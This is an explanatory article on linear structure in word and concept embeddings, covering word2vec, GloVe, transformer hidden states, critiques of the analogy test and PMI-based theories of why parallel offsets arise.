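# Linear structure in word and concept embeddings, and its use in steering models and filtering content

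## Word vectors, hidden states and the king and queen sum

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. It computes with numbers, so it needs each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector that represents a word, a whole text or an image in a model is called its embedding. A list of n numbers marks a point in n-dimensional space, so the distance and direction from one word to another can be measured. Training tends to put words with similar meanings close together. More surprisingly, for some relations, the step from one word to the other is nearly the same for every pair. For example, the step from man to woman is roughly the same as the step from king to queen. The best-known sum in the field, king minus man plus woman, therefore gives approximately queen.

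Engineers use this linear structure to steer a model, adding a vector that stands for a concept to the numbers inside the model as it runs to change what it writes. They also build filters that block a text or an image if its vector lies in the same region as the vectors for examples of an unwanted concept.

### The sum in two dimensions

A toy example with two numbers per word shows the mechanism. The first number stands for gender and the second for royalty, so man is (1, 0), woman (−1, 0), king (1, 2) and queen (−1, 2). King minus man is (0, 2), which leaves only royalty. Adding woman gives (−1, 2), which is queen. Adding the offset from man to woman, (−2, 0), to king gives the same result. The four words form the corners of a parallelogram (here a square).

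In real embeddings, no single coordinate represents gender. If the model has a gender direction at all, it is spread across hundreds of coordinates. The sum king − man + woman is also only close to the vector for queen, so a program has to search the vocabulary for the nearest word, a search known as the analogy test. This test and nearly everything else done with these vectors rely on six operations.

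| Operation | Definition | Case with the toy words |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Multiply two vectors number by number and add up the products | king · queen = (1 × −1) + (2 × 2) = 3 |
| Cosine similarity | Divide the dot product by the product of the two lengths | king and queen: 3 / (√5 × √5) = 0.6 |
| Offset | Subtract one vector from another | woman − man = (−2, 0) |
| Projection onto a direction | Take the dot product with a vector of length 1 that points that way | king onto (0, 1): 2 |
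| Difference of means | Average the examples with a concept, subtract the average of those without it | female minus male: (−1, 1) − (1, 1) = (−2, 0) |
| Linear probe | Compute a weighted sum of a vector's numbers and compare it with a threshold | weights (0, 1), threshold 1: king scores 2 (royal), man scores 0 (not royal) |

Unlike the dot product, cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. If king were twice as long, at (2, 4), its dot product with queen would double to 6, but their cosine similarity would stay at 0.6.

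The difference of means and the linear probe both give a direction for a concept. The difference of means subtracts one group's average vector from the other's. A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so its weights give whatever direction separates the two groups well. Flaws in the examples affect both methods. If the only royal example is queen and the only commoner is man, the difference of means is (−2, 2). This "royalty" direction is half gender, and the mistake can't be detected from the arithmetic alone.

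### A theory of human analogy

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram as an account of how people solve analogies forty years before the king and queen sum, in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (1973). They assumed that each concept is a point in a space, that the ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at the point C + B − A, and that people are more likely to pick an answer the closer it is to that point.

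Rumelhart and Abrahamson took the positions from an earlier experiment by Nancy Henley, whose subjects had rated how dissimilar every pair of 30 mammals was. A scaling program had turned the ratings into a three-dimensional map. Thirty-five students then ranked four possible answers to each of 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?". The answer nearest the ideal point drew 70.9% of first choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The theory also has a stronger consequence, that two quite different analogies with the same ideal point should produce the same choices. For example, "gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" share an ideal point. They report that a second experiment, built on such pairs, also supported the theory. However, the tests covered only 30 animals, and the experimenters had deliberately spaced the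 answer options at graded distances from the ideal point.

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig found that the same rule held for vectors learned from text alone. The vectors were a by-product of a recurrent neural network language model, which reads text one word at a time. When they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and added the vector for "woman", the result was closest to the vector for "queen".

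### One vector per word, learned from its neighbours

The methods that made word vectors common start from the observation that words with similar meanings appear near similar words. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, used this to develop two fast training methods, which became known as word2vec. The continuous bag-of-words method averages the vectors of the surrounding words and uses the average to predict the middle word. It worked best with four words on each side. The skip-gram method predicts the surrounding words from the middle word.

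Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word, an input vector v for when the word stands in the middle and an output vector u for when it is a neighbour. The probability of finding word c near word w is

p(c | w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / Σ exp(u(x) · v(w)),

where the sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary. This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training adjusts the vectors bit by bit so that the neighbours that really occur get higher probabilities.

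With a vocabulary of 100,000 to 10 million words, that sum takes too long to compute at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore replaced it with negative sampling. For each real pair, say France and Paris, the program draws 2 to 20 random words, depending on the size of the corpus. It then raises the dot product of the real pair and lowers the dot products of France with the random words. The program also skips many occurrences of very common words such as "the", which appear next to nearly everything and carry little information. With the usual setting of their formula, the program skips a word 90% of the time if it makes up one in every thousand words of the text.

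No step of the training uses a label for gender, royalty or capital cities. But Mikolov and colleagues chose their designs with the aim of making such sums come out right, so the parallel offsets were not a complete accident. They wrote a test of 19,544 analogy questions and counted an answer only if it was exactly the expected word. The search left out the three words in the question, a rule that later critics have emphasized. They trained several kinds of model on the same data, with 640 numbers per word. Skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family terms) and 59% of those about grammar (plurals, tenses, comparatives). The bag-of-words method scored 24% and 64%, and a recurrent network 9% and 36%. The strength of the pattern evidently depends on the training method.

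GloVe, short for "global vectors", reaches a similar place by counting first. A program goes through the corpus and records how often each word occurs near each other word. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, explain with ice and steam what the counts are good for. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near ice as near steam, and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratios were close to 1 (1.36 and 0.96). The ratios pick out what distinguishes the two words, and the raw probabilities do not. They therefore looked for vectors whose differences would encode the ratios, and arrived at the rule

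w(i) · c(k) + b(i) + b(k) = log X(i, k).

Here X(i, k) is the number of times word k occurs near word i, w is the vector for a word, c is the vector for a context word, and each b is a constant for one word. The program fits the rule by weighted least squares, ignoring pairs that never occur together. A pair's weight grows with its count until the count reaches 100.

Now write the rule once for ice and once for steam, and subtract. If the constants take up how common each word is overall, what remains is

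(w(ice) − w(steam)) · c(k) = log [P(k | ice) / P(k | steam)].

The right-hand side is about 2.2 for "solid", about −2.5 for "gas" and almost 0 for "fashion". An offset therefore reflects how two words differ in the words that appear near them. If king and queen differ in this way in the same proportions as man and woman, the two offsets should be parallel.

GloVe, trained on six billion words and using 300 numbers to represent each word, answered 71.7% of the same analogy questions correctly. The skip-gram vectors that Pennington and colleagues trained for comparison answered 69.1%. The scores are close, so the pattern cannot be a quirk of one algorithm.

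### Hidden states in a transformer

A word2vec or GloVe vector is fixed once training ends, so the word "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. Mikolov and colleagues pointed out a related weakness in their own method, which is that the meanings of "Air" and "Canada" do not easily combine into the meaning of "Air Canada," the airline.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, gets round this by recomputing. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed embedding for each. After that, every layer of the model produces a new vector for every token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer, and it depends on the text that came before. Each layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on one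 token at a time. As lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) put it, both parts add their output to a running stream. Nothing overwrites the old vector:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update.

The diagram in *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* shows the stream, usually called the residual stream, as a single line from "embed" to "unembed". In the toy space, the token "he" might enter as (1, 0). If the text has just described a coronation, attention could add (0, 2), making the hidden state (1, 2), the position of "king". To steer the model, an engineer can add another vector to the stream, just as a layer does.

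To choose the next token, the model takes the last token's hidden state after the final layer, rescales it, and computes its dot product with the output vector of each token in the vocabulary. The table of output vectors is called the unembedding. A softmax then turns the dot products into probabilities, as in skip-gram. Suppose the final hidden state is (−1, 2) and the output vectors are those of the four toy words. The scores are 5 for queen, 3 for king, 1 for woman and −1 for man, which give probabilities of about 86%, 12%, 2% and 0.2%.

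Researchers can also make this comparison before the last layer, using a method called the logit lens. Course material from Northeastern University applies it to the sentence "Miles Davis plays the ___". As updates accumulate across the layers, the hidden state moves through the space, and the most probable word changes from "thing" to "jazz", then stays at "horn" for a while and ends at "trumpet".

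In a large language model, "the vector for king" could mean the fixed input embedding, a hidden state at some layer in some sentence, or the output vector in the unembedding. Parallel offsets in one kind of vector don't prove that there are parallel offsets in the others. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a free online textbook, has a chapter on the full architecture.

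Earlier work had found that people's answers to analogies often fit a cruder rule than the parallelogram, "pick something similar to C". In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave 846 analogy problems to six language models. For five of the six, human raters preferred the model's answers to people's, though by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and the advantage disappeared when the comparison included only the most common answers. The models' answers were also closer than people's to C + B − A, as measured with GloVe vectors. This finding concerns the words the models wrote, and a model can write the right fourth word without doing this arithmetic in its hidden states.

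### Three practical questions

Anyone relying on this geometry first needs to know whether a pattern that looks parallel is real structure or an artifact of how the test answer is chosen. The linear representation hypothesis, the general claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions, has stronger and weaker forms, and a few tidy examples are consistent with all of them.

A linear probe may accurately detect royalty in a hidden state even if the later layers don't use that information. Adding the royalty vector would then do little or nothing to the text. The only way to find out whether a direction can change what a model writes is to add it and compare the output with and without it.

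Showing that a filter can rely on the direction is harder still, because the filter has to work on inputs that nobody chose as examples. In the toy space, a threshold of 1 on the royalty coordinate separates king and queen from man and woman. But a text about a monarch that uses wording the examples did not cover might land at (1, 0.9), below the threshold, and the filter would let it through.

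## Testing whether an analogy is a real regularity in word vectors

Queen may be the word nearest to king minus man plus woman because the offsets are parallel, or only because related words lie close together. Without added controls, the analogy test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Write the question as a : a* :: b : ?, for example man : woman :: king : ?, and call the expected answer b*. The standard version of the test, known as 3CosAdd, computes b − a + a* and returns the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, pointed out that when all vectors have length 1, this is the same as looking for the word with the highest value of

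cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*).

The answer to "man is to woman as king is to what?" should be similar to king, similar to woman and dissimilar to man. A word can score well by being close to king and woman, even if the vector from king to that word is not very similar to the vector from man to woman.

One large term can also swamp the other two. For London : England :: Baghdad : ?, skip-gram vectors gave Mosul instead of Iraq. Iraq is slightly closer to England (0.153 against 0.130), but Mosul is much closer to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631), and that decides the sum. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed a multiplicative variant, 3CosMul, for cosines that are not negative:

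cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001).

The small constant prevents division by zero. With these cosines, Iraq scores 0.74 and Mosul 0.69. On Mikolov and colleagues' analogy questions, usually called the Google set, the new rule raised the accuracy of skip-gram vectors from 62.7% to 66.7%. For plain count vectors, which have one coordinate for every context a word can occur in, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 68.2%. The vectors themselves did not change, so accuracy depends on both the vectors and the scoring rule.

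### Allowing the input words as answers

In a new toy example, man is at (1, 1), woman at (0, 1), king at (2, 5) and queen at (−1, 4). King minus man plus woman is (1, 5). Its cosine similarity is about 0.983 with king, 0.981 with woman, 0.904 with queen and 0.832 with man, so king is the nearest word and queen is third. Standard programs return queen only because they exclude the three words in the question from the search.

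Yet the two offsets in this example point in nearly the same direction. Woman minus man is (−1, 0), queen minus king is (−3, −1), and their cosine is 0.95. The sum king − man + woman misses queen mainly because the second offset is about three times as long as the first. If all four vectors are first scaled to length 1, the sum points almost exactly at queen, with a cosine of 0.9997, compared with 0.964 for woman and 0.797 for king. Anyone who publishes an analogy score should therefore state how they scaled the vectors.

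Scaling vectors to length 1 does not generally stop b from being the most common answer with real embeddings. In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) scaled GloVe and word2vec vectors this way and still got b most often when the program was allowed to return it. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) had already tested skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and web text, and found that the word nearest to the sum was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%.

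People also rule out "king" as an answer to the king question, so excluding the input words isn't cheating. Linzen objects that a rule built into the solver is not evidence about the geometry of the space. The rule also forces a wrong answer when the right one is an input. For example, it prevents the program from answering "white" to snow : white :: sugar : ?.

### How excluded inputs produced sensational examples of bias

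This harm became public in the debate about gender bias. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, 2016) used analogies to show stereotypes in word vectors and argued for removing those stereotypes. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (*Fair is Better than Sensational*, 2019) changed the code so that it could return the input words, then reran the best-known examples on Google's skip-gram vectors, which were trained on news text.

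| Question | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |

The original code could not have returned "doctor" for a woman, whatever the vectors were. The search in the right-hand column returns b for most questions on most subjects, so "doctor" is the expected answer and doesn't show that the vectors are free of bias. Nissim and colleagues say that embeddings do contain human biases, but they think other methods measure them better.

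With the same vectors, allowing the input words as answers cut accuracy on the whole Google analogy set from 74% to 21% for 3CosAdd and from 75% to 47% for 3CosMul.

They also found that minor settings could change the answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a scoring formula that compares offsets directly but accepts only pairs of words within a set distance of each other, and they limited the vocabulary to the 50,000 most frequent words. With those settings, man : doctor :: woman : ? gives "midwife". With 100,000 words, it gives "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th in frequency and so was excluded from the smaller vocabulary.

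Selective reporting also made some analogies look more regular than they were. Thomas Manzini and colleagues published several biased analogies in 2019. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce them, one of the reported words had an average position of 7,172 in the list of answers. In the first version of their work, Manzini and colleagues accidentally reversed the query and still found answers that seemed to confirm the bias they were looking for. A tester can guard against this by fixing the queries in advance and publishing the top answers in order.

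### Running the test without the offset

"Car" and "cars" occur in similar contexts, so "cars" may well be the nearest neighbour of "car". A program that ignores the offset would then still get the plural right. Linzen measured how often this happens, using baselines that omit or reverse part of the question. One returns the nearest neighbour of b, ignoring a and a*. Another ignores only a and returns the word closest to a* + b. A third subtracts the offset from b instead of adding it. All of them exclude the input words from their answers, as 3CosAdd does.

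For vectors trained with a window of five words on each side, 3CosAdd had an average accuracy of 60% over the 14 relations in the Google set. The nearest neighbour of b alone gave about 24%, and a* + b, which leaves out the subtraction, gave about 31%, roughly half the standard score. For plurals, the nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, and moving from b in the wrong direction still gave 45%. Rogers and colleagues note that the full test improved on the nearest-neighbour result for plurals by only 10%. A high score on plurals is therefore mostly evidence that the vectors for singular and plural forms are close together.

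The baselines can also change which embedding looks best. Linzen's vectors with a two-word window had the lowest accuracy of the three sets he compared, at 53%, but they beat the a* + b baseline by 41 points. Vectors with a ten-word window scored 58% but beat it by only 26 points. The two-word vectors are therefore better candidates for finding consistent offsets.

Linzen then reversed every question. If debug : debugging :: scream : ? works because of a consistent offset, debugging : debug :: screaming : ? should work equally well, since the offset is the same with its sign changed. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For common capitals and their countries it fell from 90% to 53%, and for US cities and their states from 69% to 17%. Many cities lie in one state, and a single offset can't lead back to all of them. That doesn't explain the drop for capitals, since each country has only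 one. Across relations, the change in 3CosAdd accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from how crowded each neighbourhood is. The drop therefore doesn't show that the offsets are inconsistent, because the score also depends on the neighbourhoods.

The wrong answers are also worth checking for repeated words. In Levy and Goldberg's tests of skip-gram vectors, 39% of errors were words that the program wrongly returned at least ten times for the same relation. For example, it wrongly answered "Fresno" 82 times to questions about cities and states. Such a word is close to many of the vector sums, whatever the offset.

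### Comparing the offsets themselves

Levy and Goldberg tried replacing the sum in 3CosAdd with a search for the word x for which x − b points most nearly the same way as a* − a. Accuracy on the Google set fell from 62.7% to 14.5%. Matching direction alone doesn't keep the answer close to b, so the search for king's counterpart can return a feminine word that has nothing to do with royalty. On another test, where the program only had to rank a given list of related pairs, the direction rule did better than 3CosAdd, at 44.8% against 38.5%. The offsets evidently carry some information, but not enough to pick one word out of a whole vocabulary.

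Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out why. Write the known offset as o = a* − a and the one to be recovered as p = b* − b. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is the dot product of b + o with b*, which splits into three parts:

(b + o) · b* = b · b* + o · p + o · b.

The first part depends on how similar the two words in the second pair are, king and queen in the example. Only o · p compares the offsets. The last part doesn't involve the answer. With the toy positions above, the parts are 18, 3 and −2, which add to 19. Nearly the whole score comes from the closeness of king and queen, although the offsets have a cosine of 0.95.

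Fournier and colleagues computed the parts of the analogy score for the Google News vectors on 40 relations. The similarity between the two words in a pair was the largest part. The agreement between offsets was positive for every relation, but almost always smaller than that similarity.

The same algebra explains why b wins when the inputs can compete. For vectors of length 1, b* beats b only if

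o · p > 1 − cos(b, b*).

The right-hand side is half the squared length of p. If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine must therefore exceed 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. Grammatical inflections were the best group of relations, and their average cosine in the Google News vectors was 0.295, or about 73 degrees. So b can still rank above the correct answer even when the offsets agree far more than chance would allow.

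Rogers and colleagues had explained the same failure differently, by supposing that the offset is usually too short to move the sum away from b. Fournier and colleagues measured the offsets and found them about as long as the word vectors. The sum therefore moves far from b, but b is still the nearest word to it. Since Fournier and colleagues measured the lengths and Rogers and colleagues only inferred them, the failure seems to come from the directions of the offsets, not their length.

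Parallel offsets aren't enough evidence either. Suppose that countries are in one region of the space and capitals in another, with France at (1, 0), China at (1, 1), Paris at (11, 1) and Beijing at (11, 0). The offsets from each country to its capital are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 0.98. But the offsets from France to Beijing and from China to Paris are both (10, 0), so their cosine is 1. The vectors separate countries from capitals but don't encode which capital belongs to which country.

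Fournier and colleagues test whether the offsets in a relation are more parallel for true word pairs than for shuffled ones. They keep the first words of the relation in place, permute the second words so that no true pair remains, and compute the cosines between all the resulting offsets. After 50 shuffles, they calculate the AUC, which here is the chance that a cosine between two true offsets is higher than a cosine between two shuffled ones. They call this the pairing consistency score. A score of 0.5 means the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and a score of 1 means every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one.

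| Type of relation | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with inputs allowed | Mean cosine of offsets, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (follow, followed) | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (same, sameness) | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world (Athens, Greece) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
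| Word meaning (clean, dirty) | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For inflections, most of the parallelism depends on matching each word with its own partner. For facts about the world, the parallelism falls only from 0.198 to 0.170 when the partners are shuffled, so these offsets mostly lead from one region to another, as in the toy example with the capitals. Facts score higher than word formation on the standard test but lower on pairing consistency. The ranking of the embeddings also changes between the two measures. Numberbatch, whose makers added knowledge from outside the text, answered only 36.0% of the inflection questions correctly under the standard rule, against 68.6% for the Google News vectors, but its pairing consistency was higher, at 0.924.

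### Changing the relations

Fournier and colleagues took their relations from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built BATS in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* because the Google set is unbalanced. Country and capital pairs make up 56.7% of the Google set's questions about meaning. The Association for Computational Linguistics' reference page *Google analogy test set (State of the art)* adds that researchers usually report only averages, although accuracy on single relations ranges from 10.5% to 99.4%. BATS has ten relations of each of the four types in the table above, with 50 word pairs per relation, and accepts more than one answer where several are correct.

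Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, contrast GloVe's reported 75% on the Google set with its result of under 30% on BATS. Those two figures come from different training runs, but Gladkova and colleagues also tested a single GloVe model on both sets, and it scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. Fournier and colleagues' figures for GloVe show which kinds of analogy lower the score: 64.5% on inflections, 28.1% on facts about the world, 16.7% on word formation and 8.0% on word meaning.

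Accuracy varies widely even within these types. A count-based model that Gladkova and colleagues trained scored 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 25% on male and female pairs such as king and queen, and 16% on exact synonyms. It scored 0% on adding "-less" to a noun and on matching animals to their shelters. Some errors were again neighbourhood effects, such as completing cherry : red :: potato : ? with "potatoes".

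Vectors can contain a relation and still score low on BATS, because the exclusion rule blocks some correct answers. This is probably why the Google News vectors did slightly better on facts when the input words were allowed as answers. A high score may show little about reasoning, because both sets consist largely of grammatical relations, as Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) observe in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*. Anyone who knows try : trying can complete the same pattern for the invented verb "zoop" without knowing what it means.

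Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy on BATS fell as the distance between the words grew, especially the distance between b and b*. In nearly 40% of the correctly answered questions, b and b* were within ten neighbours of each other. Every word takes part in many relations, and no embedding can place it close to all the words it is related to. They argue that a score therefore mainly reflects whether the embedding happens to place words close together for the relations that the test's makers picked.

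Rogers and colleagues also doubted that the offsets are regular. To get from "marry" to "remarry", they tried the offsets of ten verb pairs, among them tell : retell and adjust : readjust. Only apply : reapply gave "remarry". The others led to words such as "marrying", "marries" and "fiancée", often by a narrow margin. The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same in every test, so it can't explain why only one offset worked. The offsets must differ, even for a prefix with such a plain meaning. Rogers and colleagues think better training text would not fully fix this, because speakers do not use "again" and "re-" in the same proportions with every verb.

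### Consistent directions despite poor arithmetic

The remarry experiment shows that one pair's offset is a poor substitute for another's. The ten offsets could still share a component that is obscured by larger differences between the verbs. Word formation, the type that includes "re-", has a pairing consistency of 0.679 in the Google News vectors. For this reason, Fournier and colleagues reject the analogy test but not the regularities it was meant to measure.

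Averaging brings out a shared component. If N offsets of length 1 have a mean cosine of m with each other, their mean cosine with their own average direction is

√(1/N + m(N − 1)/N).

With 50 pairs and m = 0.295, the value for inflections, this comes to about 0.56. The average of many offsets is therefore a better guide to the relation than the offset of any one pair. But the formula also gives 0.14 for 50 offsets with m = 0, which share no common direction, so a tester has to compare the result with that baseline. Computing the average from some of the pairs and checking it on the rest is safer still.

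Rogers and colleagues compared 3CosAdd with LRCos, which trains a classifier on many examples of the target class (sister, wife, woman) and then picks the word close to king that also fits the class. LRCos was much more accurate on BATS and did just as well when the input words were allowed as answers. The vectors therefore contained information that 3CosAdd could not retrieve, so a low 3CosAdd score can reflect a bad test rather than missing information. But LRCos needs only a recognisable class of words, which is a weaker regularity than a constant offset. Like 3CosAdd, it did worse when the answer lay far from b (king in this example).

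### What each pattern of results justifies

These controls need only the vectors and a list of word pairs, so there is little excuse for reporting 3CosAdd alone. The table lists the strongest claim that each pattern of results supports. Each claim holds only for the embedding, relation and word pairs tested.

| Pattern of results | What one can say |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is high with the inputs excluded, and nobody has run other controls | The expected word is often the nearest one left near the sum. The offsets may or may not be parallel. |
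| The nearest neighbour of b does about as well as the full test | Words with this relation lie close together. |
| The offsets are parallel, but shuffled pairs are just as parallel | The two classes of words occupy different regions. The vectors need not show which words belong together. |
| True pairs are clearly more parallel than shuffled pairs, but accuracy is low with the inputs allowed | The relation has a consistent direction. The offset of a single pair is too imprecise for arithmetic. |
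| True pairs are clearly more parallel, and accuracy stays high with the inputs allowed and the questions reversed | One pair's offset can replace another's, so the parallelogram is a fair description. |
| True pairs are no more parallel than shuffled pairs, but a trained classifier finds the answers | The vectors contain usable information about the relation, but not as a constant offset. |

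## Predicting which relations will form parallel offsets

The offsets between verbs and their past tenses are fairly parallel, but those between opposites such as clean and dirty are barely parallel at all. Much of the difference comes from the company that words keep in text. A relation gives parallel offsets if it changes a word's neighbours in the same proportions for every pair. For king and queen, the condition is

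p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman) for every context word c,

where p(c | king) is the probability of finding c within a few words of king. Pennington and colleagues relied on an approximate version of this condition when they designed GloVe. As Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, point out, both ratios should be about 1 for a neutral word such as "food", above 1 for "Henry" and below 1 for "Elizabeth".

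### From equal ratios to equal offsets

Suppose "he" makes up 3% of the words near king, 1% near queen, 1.2% near man and 0.4% near woman. The difference is 2 percentage points between king and queen, but only 0.8 between man and woman. Both pairs have a ratio of 3, though, so the differences between their natural logarithms are equal, at about 1.1.

PMI builds this logarithm into a measure of how strongly two words attract each other:

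PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)].

When we subtract the PMI of queen from that of king, p(c) cancels:

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [p(c | king) / p(c | queen)].

We can represent each word by a vector that lists its PMI with every context word in the vocabulary. If the ratio condition holds for every context word, the offset from queen to king equals the offset from woman to man, and king − man + woman is exactly queen. A context word that breaks the condition causes an error only in its own coordinate.

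Word2vec never computes this table, but it comes close to compressing it. In another paper of 2014, Levy and Goldberg showed that skip-gram with negative sampling, given enough dimensions, fits the text best when

v(w) · u(c) = PMI(w, c) − log k,

where k is the number of random words drawn for each real pair. The constant log k is the same for every word, so it disappears from any offset. However, real embeddings squeeze tens of thousands of coordinates into a few hundred, and their dot products only approximate PMI. A full explanation therefore has to cover both why the parallelogram survives the compression and which relations meet the ratio condition in the first place.

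### How the parallelogram survives compression

The approximation is rough. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to PMI values from Wikipedia, the average error was 17%. Solving an analogy involves six dot products, and the best answer usually beats the second best by a small margin, so errors of this size could easily have produced wrong answers.

Their explanation starts with a simplified model of how text is produced. A point representing the current topic wanders slowly through the space. At each step, the probability that a word appears is proportional to the exponential of the dot product between its vector and the topic point. Neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic, so words whose vectors point the same way tend to occur together. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, PMI(w, w′) is approximately the dot product of the two vectors divided by the number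 of dimensions, d.

Under this model, the ratio condition gives one noisy equation about the offset for each context word. There are far more equations than unknowns, so much of the noise averages out, as it does when fitting a line to many scattered points. With n words in the vocabulary and d dimensions, the relative error is multiplied by about √(d/n). For the Wikipedia vocabulary of 68,430 words and 300 dimensions, that factor is 0.066, a fifteenfold reduction. But averaging only removes noise unrelated to the main directions of the word vectors, so the error remains if a relation works differently for a whole topic, such as politics.

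To test the prediction, they computed the direction that best summarised the offsets for each of the 14 relations in the Google analogy set. The offsets had an average cosine of 0.51 with this direction, ranging from 0.35 to 0.72 across relations, and only 0.035 with the next most important direction. The 0.51 is somewhat inflated because they computed the direction from the same offsets, and they made no comparison with shuffled pairs. Still, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when they grouped similar offsets and replaced each one with its group's direction.

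This account assumes the ratio condition. It explains how an embedding can preserve a parallelogram in the word counts, but it doesn't predict which relations have one.

### An exact formula for the error

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, make no assumption about how the vectors are spread. They start from paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to appear around both, so the analogy holds to the extent that {queen, man} paraphrases {king, woman}. For any context word c, the amount by which the sum misses queen is

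PMI(queen, c) − [PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c)] = P + D(king, woman) − D(queen, man).

The paraphrase error P is log [p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman)]. It is zero if c is equally likely to appear near both pairs. The dependence term D(x, y) measures how much more strongly x and y are associated when c is nearby than in general.

The two dependence terms can both be large and still add little error, because one is subtracted from the other. If they are 0.4 and 0.35, only 0.05 is left. They plausibly nearly cancel here because each pair contains one royal and one non-royal word, and one male and one female word. A plain sum such as man + royal ≈ king has no second dependence term to offset the first, and the constant log k doesn't cancel either, so such sums should be less reliable than analogies.

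The formula follows from the definition of probability, so it holds for any four words, even unrelated ones. It is useful because it separates the ways an analogy can fail. It also shows that a large error in the full PMI table may disappear when the table is compressed, so four words can form a neat parallelogram in an embedding even if the ratio condition doesn't hold in the text.

Allen and Hospedales extend the result to embeddings by assuming that compression roughly preserves addition. A least-squares fit preserves it exactly, but for word2vec their only support is the observation that analogies work. They also define an analogy as a case where adding and removing the same words turns man into king and woman into queen. Whether an analogy that people accept meets this definition can only be determined by checking the text.

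Many relations require a geometry other than parallel offsets. Allen's (2022) thesis, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, extended the analysis to databases of facts such as "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland". It sorted relations into types and derived an expected geometric pattern for each. Models predicted facts of a given type better when their way of representing the relation more closely matched the expected pattern.

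### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose a reason for the ratio condition. They describe a word as a list of binary attributes, such as male or female and royal or common, and assume that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others.

In the simplest version, each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1. Two words co-occur 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would if they share the attribute's value, and 1 − s times as often if they differ. Multiplying these factors across all the attributes gives the co-occurrence ratio p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)), whose logarithm is PMI.

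Let gender have strength 0.5 and royalty 0.8, and take king as the context word. Another occurrence of king shares both attributes with it, so the ratio is 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7. Man shares only gender, which gives 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Woman shares neither, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and queen shares only royalty, which gives 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9.

| | Near king | Near queen | Near man | Near woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
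| King, ratio | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Man, ratio | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Woman, ratio | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| King − man + woman, from ratios | 2.5 | 1.1 | −1.5 | 1.9 |
| Queen, ratio | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| King − man + woman, from logarithms | −0.105 | 0.993 | −2.303 | −1.204 |
| Queen, logarithm | −0.105 | 0.993 | −2.303 | −1.204 |

With raw ratios, the sum gives 2.5 in the first column, where queen has 0.9. It also gives a negative ratio, which is impossible. King is the nearest of the four words to the sum. With logarithms, the sum matches queen in every column.

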